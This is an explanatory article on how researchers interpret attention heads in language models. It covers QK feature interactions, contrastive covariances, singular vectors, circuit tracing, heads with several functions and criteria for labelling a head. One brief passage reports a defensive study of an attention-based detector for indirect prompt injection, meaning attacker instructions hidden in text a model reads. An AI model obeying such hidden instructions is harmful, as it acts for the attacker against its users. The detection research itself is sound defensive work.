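Researchers explain the score before the softmax, $x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} / \sqrt{d_k}$, by writing $x_i$ and $x_j$ as sums of features, such as a direction for "this word is a surname". The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions. It is trained to reconstruct the model's vectors accurately while using few directions for each one. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

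With such a dictionary, the vector at position $i$ becomes

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + c + e_i$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(x_i)$ is how active it is, $c$ is a constant and $e_i$ is the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The score is linear in each of its two vectors, so substituting this sum for both and multiplying out gives

$$\frac{x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\, \frac{d_a W_{QK} d_b^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{terms with } c \text{ or } e$$

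Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the reading position with one at the source. The fraction is the pair's strength, and it depends only on the dictionary and the head's weights.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Kettle" and "Mr Pond" and has just reached "Mrs" again. At this second "Mrs", the feature "current token is Mrs" has activation 2 and "a name comes next" has activation 1. At "Kettle", "previous token was Mrs" has activation 1 and "surname" has activation 2. The table shows, for each pair of features, the product of their activations and an invented strength for that pair.

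| Feature at "Mrs" | With "previous token was Mrs" | With "surname" |
|---|---|---|
| Current token is Mrs | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 |
| A name comes next | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

Half of the score of 6 for "Kettle" comes from the repeated "Mrs" and half from "Kettle" being a surname. A map of the attention weights could not show this split.

If 50 features are active at each position, the sum has 2,500 terms, so the method is useful only if a few of them dominate. In an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), most interactions were weak and one pair was much stronger than any other.

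### QK attributions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They call the terms QK attributions and list them by size. To decide which heads to examine, they also calculate how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another in the next layer. This contribution combines the head's attention weight with what its OV circuit does to the first feature.

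One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The relevant heads tended to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" but left the values unchanged. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

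They had to make this change in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads reduced that number by more than half, which suggests that those heads otherwise compensate for the change. The experiment therefore supports an explanation of a group of heads, not of any single head.

A second example shows why the signs of the terms matter. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Different heads carry information from "banana" to the colour word in each case. In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score, and "red" and "banana" lowers it. In discordance heads, the signs are reversed. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of both sets of heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

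The method leaves several things unexplained:

- The error terms can hide the origin of a feature. In a multiple-choice question, the heads matched a "correct answer" feature at the right option, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. But Kamath and colleagues could only partly trace how the model had worked out which option was correct.
- Many models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, a method called rotary position embedding. The strength of a feature pair then depends on the distance between the two words, which the basic formula leaves out.
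- The terms add up to the score, not to the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

### A head that matches rhymes

The decomposition is most useful when the match isn't visible in the words. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found such a case with *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing a model's attention heads. In one text, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared before, so this can't be ordinary induction.

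The features show what the head matches:

| | Ordinary induction head | Rhyme-matching head |
|---|---|---|
| Feature at the reading position | Current token is X | "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Feature at the source | Previous token was X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| What the head reads there | Current token is Y | Current token is a line break |
| What it writes | Say Y | Say a line break |

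Only the QK circuit is unusual. Once the head attends to the line break, it copies the break like any other induction head, which helps the model predict that the new line also ends after the rhyming word. The usual induction score would underrate this head because it counts only repeated tokens. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match a word with its translation, its opposite or a related kinship term, such as "aunt" with "uncle".

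The evidence for the rhyme match comes from attention patterns and attributions, without an intervention like the one on "Aunt Sally". A direct test would replace "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme, such as "night", and check whether the attention disappears. Attributions for single examples can also miss the limits of a rule, as happened in the same study with another head, which handles years.

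### Contrastive covariances

A sparse autoencoder is expensive to train, and its features may not be the ones a head uses. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), does without one. The researcher chooses a property, collects pairs of queries and keys that match on it and pairs that don't, and subtracts the averages:

$$\Delta C = \text{average of } q^{\top} k \text{ over matches} - \text{average of } q^{\top} k \text{ over mismatches}$$

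Each $q^{\top} k$ is a table of products, with one entry for every number in the query times every number in the key. Suppose the first number in both is 1 for fruit and −1 for vehicles, and the second is always 5. With equally many fruit and vehicles, the two averages and their difference are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

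The large shared part cancels, leaving only the direction for the category. In a real head, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in the query and key spaces and shows how many are needed to represent the property.

Lee and colleagues applied this to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category, a type of head that Sen Sharma and colleagues had described. Each of five categories took up a single direction. Lee and colleagues then swapped the keys of two items only within the five-dimensional space these directions span. Much of the attention moved from the requested item to the other one, while swapping within a random five-dimensional space had far less effect. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so the heads also use something other than these five directions.

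Another experiment used prompts that place nine objects in nine labelled boxes and ask which box holds, say, the jam. A head could find the right box by the jam's position in the list or by the word "jam" itself. Position needed two or three dimensions, and the word needed nine or ten. Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

These interventions test what directs the attention, but not whether the model's answer changes as a result. The method also finds only properties that someone has thought of in advance. If fruit in the prompts tended to come earlier than vehicles, $\Delta C$ would mix category with position. In a toy model with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions only when the head had enough room for all the features, because otherwise the head packed them into overlapping directions.

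### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

The weights of a head also suggest a set of directions, without any dictionary or choice of property. A singular value decomposition writes the QK matrix as a sum of paired directions, $u_k$ for the reading position and $v_k$ for the source, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. The score becomes

$$x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)$$

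A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 terms, compared with thousands of feature pairs. But these terms explain the head's attention only if the singular vectors correspond to features, and there is no obvious reason they should. Singular vectors are at right angles by definition, but a model usually has more features than dimensions, so its features can't all be at right angles.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) proved that a head's singular vectors match the model's features exactly in a simple case, where the head learns to attend whenever one particular feature is at the reading position and another is at the source. This requires the model's features to be spread evenly in all directions. If they are not, the singular vectors are distorted versions of the features.

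They also trained small models with known features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs that the head had to match, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors, partly because training moved these features to right angles to each other. Giving each pair a different target strength also helped, because the decomposition can't separate pairs of equal strength. When the features were about as unevenly spread as in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75. A similarity of 0.75 means an angle of about 41 degrees, so a singular vector can help identify a feature even when their directions differ.

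Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether the directions line up with them. If they do, a few terms should account for most of a head's preference for a token. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough for the heads the model uses to complete sentences like "John gave a drink to". When the researchers rotated the directions at random but kept their strengths, a few terms were no longer enough.

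The count may make the heads look simpler than they are. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, but other terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, −3 and −1, the total is 1 and the count is also 1, because the first term alone exceeds the total, even though the other two reduce it from 5 to 1. The test also included no intervention on the real models, and some heads showed much less concentration than others.

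The explanation for where a head attends may also lie outside its own matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into parts that can span several heads. One query part and one key part interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. Both are largest in L1H1, the model's clearest previous-token head, but they also contribute to the same behaviour in other heads.

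### Tracing the signals back to earlier components

None of these decompositions identifies which component put a feature in the residual stream. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), adds this step in a method called ACC++. It takes one head and one pair of positions and works as follows:

1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward blocks, plus the original embedding.
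2. Split each output along the head's singular vectors. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold, usually 1.5 to 2.5 times what an even spread would give. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention.
5. Repeat the procedure for each earlier head that sent a signal.

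The method needs one run of the model per prompt and no second prompt for comparison. It also works for models with rotary position embeddings, because it applies the rotations to the token vectors and leaves the QK matrix fixed. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the average circuit it found in GPT-2 small had 154 connections, compared with 639 under an earlier version of the method.

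The circuits differ between prompts that look alike. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and name mover 9.9 matches that signal. When the correct name comes first, 9.9 receives different signals, with vaguer labels about parallel structure. If the prompts are evenly split between the two orders, a single description of what 9.9 matches would be wrong for about half of them.

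A language model wrote a label for each signal based on 40 texts that activated it strongly, and a judge model checked the label against 20 of those texts and 20 random ones. This test is lenient because it reuses texts the label was based on, and new texts would be fairer. The labels passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The lower rate in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three, suggests that labels may be less reliable for models in current use.

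The causal evidence is better. Removing the selected signals changed the models' performance on the name task more than removing random signals did, although it barely altered the residual stream. However, step 4 shows only that removing these signals is enough to lower the attention weight, and removing a smaller set might also lower it. Franco and colleagues also stop tracing at feed-forward blocks, so if one of these blocks supplied the signal, the trace doesn't show why.

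### The comparison changes the explanation

Suppose the head can attend to only three positions in the story about Mrs Kettle. "Kettle" has a score of 6. "Pond" is a surname but doesn't follow "Mrs", so its score is 3. The word "the" has neither feature, so its score is 0. The attention weights are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002.

The raw score gave equal credit to the repeated "Mrs" and to "Kettle" being a surname. But being a surname can't explain why the head prefers "Kettle" to "Pond", because both are surnames. The credit depends on the comparison:

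| "Kettle" compared with | Credit to "previous token was Mrs" | Credit to "surname" |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) |
| "Pond" | 3 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| The average of both | 3 (67%) | 1.5 (33%) |
| An even spread of attention | 0.49 (79%) | 0.13 (21%) |

The third row is the comparison that Franco, Loughridge and Crovella used in their test on real models. The last row uses the formula that ACC++ uses to rank signals. It scales all the scores up from zero, where the weights are equal, to their actual values, and adds up each signal's effect on the weight along the way:

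$$\int_0^1 a_s(t)\Big(c_s - \sum_j a_j(t)\, c_j\Big)\, dt$$

Here $c_j$ is what the signal adds to the score of source $j$, $s$ is the source to be explained, and $a_j(t)$ is the attention weight on source $j$ when the scores are scaled to a fraction $t$ of their full size. A signal that adds the same amount to every source gets no credit, as it should, since the softmax cancels it.

Attention between two positions can also change when nothing about that pair has changed. If the story mentions "Mrs Kettle" twice and both occurrences score 6, the weight on each falls to 0.49, although the features and their interactions are the same as before. Competition can also make a head attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind if it isn't. Luger and colleagues point out that someone who studies one pair of positions at a time would miss this. Kamath and colleagues can list the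 terms for every position, but have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter.

An explanation should therefore name the token it compares the cue with. In a head that attends to the first token by default, the first token is usually the best choice, because the cue has to outscore it to receive any attention.

### Rules for when a feature appears

The description can also include competition. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that predict when a feature appears in a head's output. They combined two numbers for each pair of input features: how strongly the pair attracts attention, and how much the source feature raises the output feature.

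If a source feature attracts high attention and strongly raises an output, the result is a skip-gram rule, such as one that promotes "English" when "speaks" appears after a Canadian city. An absence rule arises when another source feature attracts even more attention but lowers that output, as "Montreal" would in this example. A counting rule depends on how often a word occurs.

In GPT-2 small, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the output features well. But the rules were tested only on distinguishing a feature's 100 strongest examples from 100 texts where it was inactive, which is easier than predicting weak or moderate activity. The rules worked less well in later layers.

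Absence rules are hard to find by reading examples, because the competing word is missing from the examples that activate a feature most. One feature responded to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address, but "twitter" drew attention away and suppressed the feature. To test such rules, Friedman and colleagues added a competing word to the start of texts that activated a feature. The activation fell further with each copy they added. They ran this test only in the first layer, where features correspond closely to single words.

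These rules assume that one pair of features determines the attention, and that the source feature that attracts the attention also produces the output. The second assumption fails for a previous-token head, which attends by position and copies whatever is at that position. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

### Training a model to attend to less

All these methods would be easier to apply if heads attended to fewer positions. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) train a finished model further to make its attention sparser. They add a gate to each pair of positions, which multiplies the ordinary attention weight by 1 if open and 0 if closed. The probability that a gate is open depends on the query and the key. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below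 a set limit.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before training | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Training time on one graphics card | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Their predictions became slightly worse, although Draye and colleagues describe the result as sparsity without a drop in performance. A rise of 0.02 or 0.04 in the loss means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 2% or 4%. OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from short texts, with 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a sparse Llama model with 1 billion parameters was as good as a dense one at finding hidden facts.

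The circuits were much smaller in the sparse GPT-2. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, with activation patching, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the original model's preference for the right letter, and 9 in the sparse model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect of "large" on the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. The sparse model also stopped using the first token as a sink after the early layers, probably because a head with closed gates writes nothing and so doesn't have to place its attention anywhere.

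However, an explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original. On two tasks, only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. Individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues regard this reorganization as the purpose of the method, which is reasonable for someone who plans to use the sparse model. For explaining why a head in the original model attends to a word, the sparse version provides only hypotheses, which have to be tested on the original.

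## Checking a head's role on ordinary text

Researchers usually explain a head's attention using examples from the task that led them to the head. On other text, the same head may match different features and write different information, which can cause practical problems. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector that uses a few heads, selected on synthetic examples, to find instructions that an attacker hides in text a model will read. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on one dataset of simple attacks but 0.57, close to guessing, on attacks against models that carry out tasks with tools.

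Some heads keep their role on ordinary text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used synthetic sequences to find four induction heads in the model OLMoE, then removed them on web text. Where induction should help, removing them affected the model's top prediction 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

### How to run the check

1. Run the model on a large random sample of text similar to its training data. For each pair of positions, record the head's attention weight and the length of the vector it writes as a result.
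2. Sort the pairs by that length, so that attention to a sink doesn't fill the top of the list. Read the strongest examples and a random selection of weaker ones.
3. Collect the head's queries, keys and outputs for the strongest pairs. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to plot each set along the few directions in which it varies most. Separate clusters suggest separate functions.
4. Write a rule that predicts when the head attends, and to what.
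5. Test the rule on constructed inputs and on ordinary text that played no part in writing it. Count the cases where the predicted attention doesn't occur, as well as the cases of strong attention that the rule misses.

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis for this kind of work and published its interface code. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so a researcher can often read a head's strongest examples without running anything.

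The sample has to be fairly large, because a function that accounts for 1% of a head's strong attention has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 random examples and a 5% chance of being absent from 300. PCA can also mislead, since two functions may overlap in the few directions plotted, or clusters may differ in ways that don't affect attention. Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA only to suggest hypotheses.

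### Line widths, split words and years

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Some early heads help the model work out the width by attending from one line break to the previous one.

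When Luger and colleagues examined one of these line-width heads on a broad sample of text, they found two more functions:

| Function | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring line width | A line break | The previous line break |
| Joining split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Joining split years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |

Most of the examples they read fitted one of the three functions, and the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters. Researchers call a head with several unrelated functions polysemantic. The prose Gurnee and colleagues used almost certainly contained split words too, but they were studying line breaks and had little reason to look at attention elsewhere in the text. Examining only a narrow set of positions can therefore hide a head's other functions, even when the text is varied.

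The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and QK attributions for single examples suggested that the head handled all of them. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This limit was not visible in the examples or attributions, so a rule needs testing at the edges of the range it covers.

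The evidence for three functions comes from attention patterns and clusters, not from removing the head. Luger and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by building three heads, each with one of the functions, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

A head can have several functions whose outputs later layers can distinguish. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write in dozens of directions, so it could represent line widths in one and years in another.

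### One function that looks like many

Kamath and colleagues first noticed the answer-selection head in their work on multiple-choice questions. In a broad sample of text, none of the head's strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. PCA didn't help clarify the head's role, because its activations formed one continuous cloud.

Luger and colleagues then compared QK attributions for a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue. In each, features in the query indicated what kind of content the model was about to produce, and features in the key marked content as relevant. The head then copied that content. But the three cases used entirely different features, so a list of active features would have suggested that the head had several functions.

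The researchers passed these features through the head's key weights to find out whether the head treats them alike. Features that were nearly at right angles in the residual stream became similar. As a simple example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are at right angles, but a head that adds the two numbers gives both a key of 1. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most similar to a year feature after this step were all about years.

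Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, finding and copying the relevant content the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples. The description is also so loose that almost any useful copying would fit it, which makes a counterexample hard to recognize.

### The item that doesn't belong

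A third head attended mostly between places, with some people and sports teams. Its attention did not fit the obvious guess that it links teams with their players. It attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

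They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A random choice among the five would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

The weights of the head explain this result. Luger and colleagues collected a query for each country and a key for each city from short, neutral sentences. They subtracted the average query and the average key to remove what all countries or all cities have in common, then measured cosine similarities:

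| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | 0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | 0.01 |

A country and its cities start out similar, and the QK circuit reverses the sign of that similarity, which lowers the scores of the matching cities. The softmax then gives most of the weight to the remaining city, so the head doesn't need to detect that this city is foreign. If four matching cities each score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention and the others about 9% each.

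On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. The 98% figure measures how well the rule works on sentences written to fit it, not how much of the head's attention it explains. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does, even with places.

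### Why the token can mislead

In one puzzling example, from a passage about a trip to Zambia, 87% of the head's attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") went to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest interaction in the QK attributions was between an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key at "a".

The Zambia feature came from an earlier head, which attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier, and writes Zambian features at the position of "a". The later head responds to those features, which can't be inferred from the word "a" alone. Someone who sorted the later head's attention by token would have counted this example as attention to a grammatical article.

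To test this explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places:

| Place in the sentence | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The model reads from left to right, so the replacement left the vector at "a" unchanged. The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 must therefore come from the new query, and it fits the idea that the head suppresses matches. But most other countries also received far less than 0.87, so a mismatch alone doesn't account for the original weight. A further test would be to remove the Zambia feature from the key at "a" and leave "Ivory Coast" in place.

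This example also changes the rule from "attends to the odd one out", which describes only the city lists, to "attends less between places that match", which covers both cases. The item that didn't belong was at the source in the lists, but here it is at the reading position.

### How common heads with several functions are

In 2023, researchers studied a head with several functions, head 1.4, in a small model with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They classified about 5 million rows of its attention, using 5,000 samples of web text and code. The head most often attended to a few preceding tokens, but many rows fitted none of the listed patterns. They then tested three functions by forcing the head to attend only to the first token from the position where the head mattered.

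| Function | Prompts | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93 | 25 |
| Matching an indented line with a more deeply indented one | 50 | 100 | 4 |
| Attending to preceding tokens | 50 | 100 | 80 |

Making the same change at other positions had little effect, so the model relied on this head for all three functions. Attention patterns and clusters alone can't show this.

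In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) read examples of the ten learned features most closely associated with each head in GPT-2 small. All ten features were closely related to one another in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions.

They confirmed this for head 10.2 by removing each head in its layer in turn. Removing 10.2 most impaired both copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing web addresses. Wang and colleagues had classified the same head as a backup name mover.

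The 90% figure could be too high. The answer-selection head would also seem to have many functions if judged by the labels of its features. Two labels can also describe the same behaviour. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested BERT's heads for each role separately, and on average 71% of the heads that followed grammatical relations also counted as attending to nearby words. An object often stands next to its verb, so many of these heads may have only one function. The evidence is clearer when the functions have little in common. For example, *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that predicts the next item in a sequence and also completes acronyms, and calls this the cleanest such example known at the time.

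### Functions spread across heads

A single function can also be spread across several heads. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, two heads each raise the scores of several possible answers, but the right answer is the only one they both raise, so neither head's output alone is enough to identify it.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer language model. The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which moved information along its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. In another test, a sparse autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active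 features as two autoencoders trained separately.

Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that functions are spread across heads and layers. The evidence is indirect, however, because a mixture of patterns is more flexible than a single pattern and would probably fit somewhat better even if every function belonged to one head.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacement layers with thousands of small heads, or units, each of which writes in only one direction. About 25% of these units corresponded to several original heads. One unit, which predicts a repeated "you", was split almost equally between two induction heads in Pythia-160M. The method can also produce very specific descriptions. For "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B attend to the first number. One responds to numbers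 from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* provides causal evidence from a small four-layer model. Removing one learned part of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them, while removing any other part had no noticeable effect. Each of these heads seemed to copy mostly different information from those tokens.

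Yet Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model of a function that is hard to see in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Attention to recent tokens doesn't qualify, because it is visible in the individual heads.

Researchers have tried several ways to find better units than heads:

| Method | How it works | Main problem |
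|---|---|---|
| Attention replacement layer | Trains many simple heads to imitate a layer | Hard to train, with messy results |
| Multi-token transcoders | Learns features that move along mixtures of the original attention patterns | Doesn't explain the patterns |
| Autoencoders on attention outputs | Splits what a layer writes into features | Doesn't explain the patterns |
| QK diagonalization | Learns pairs of query and key features that match | The simplest version couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately with few features |
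| Low-rank sparse attention | Trains thousands of heads with one output direction each | Can split one function into many units |

Jermyn and colleagues tried the first four, and He and colleagues used the last. The main problem with the last method is that it can split one behavior across several units. In He and colleagues' results, induction on surnames, on abbreviations and in Italian text each has a separate unit.

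### When a head has earned its name

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, has the most thoroughly tested label. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the head has a more general function on web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

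McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, and 80% fitted this description. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how much of its direct effect on the output remained:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect removed}}}$$

$D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. The new label covers the original observation about names and leaves a known share of the head's effect unexplained. It still doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a word or how strongly.

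*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) tests rules in a similar way. It writes each rule as a short program and replaces the head's attention pattern with the program's output. Doing this for up to 30–40% of heads didn't significantly reduce performance on multiple-choice reasoning tasks. Because removing heads often does a model little harm, the study also compared these results with those from removing the heads and from using programs written for a different type of head.

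Even an accurate label can be too broad. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small are both induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row match. Head 5.1's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as matches got longer, while 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that giving heads separate names also hides how they are related.

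A head has earned a general name if the following conditions hold:

- The rule is precise enough to be wrong. Voita and colleagues' 90% threshold for heads that attend to a neighbouring word is one example.
- It predicts the head's attention and output on new, ordinary text, with a reported rate for both kinds of error.
- It accounts for most of the head's effect, and the researchers report how much it leaves out.
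- The label stays the same on a second sample. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), labels based on attention statistics agreed across repeated draws for 77–87% of heads.

If a head's role hasn't been checked on ordinary text, a description of that role should include the data and the measurement used. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt under study and don't expect it to be the heads' only role. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) reports that L14H11 attended only to the "Phishing" tokens on a dataset of web addresses, but had no clear attention pattern on other datasets.

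| Too broad | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| L14H11 is a phishing head. | On one dataset of web addresses, L14H11 attends from the last token to "Phishing". |
| This head finds the odd one out. | In 98% of 185 constructed lists, the country attended most to the foreign city. |
| This is the line-width head. | Linking line breaks is one of three functions observed in this head. |
| 10.2 completes web addresses. | Of the heads in layer 10, removing 10.2 did the most damage to completing web addresses. |
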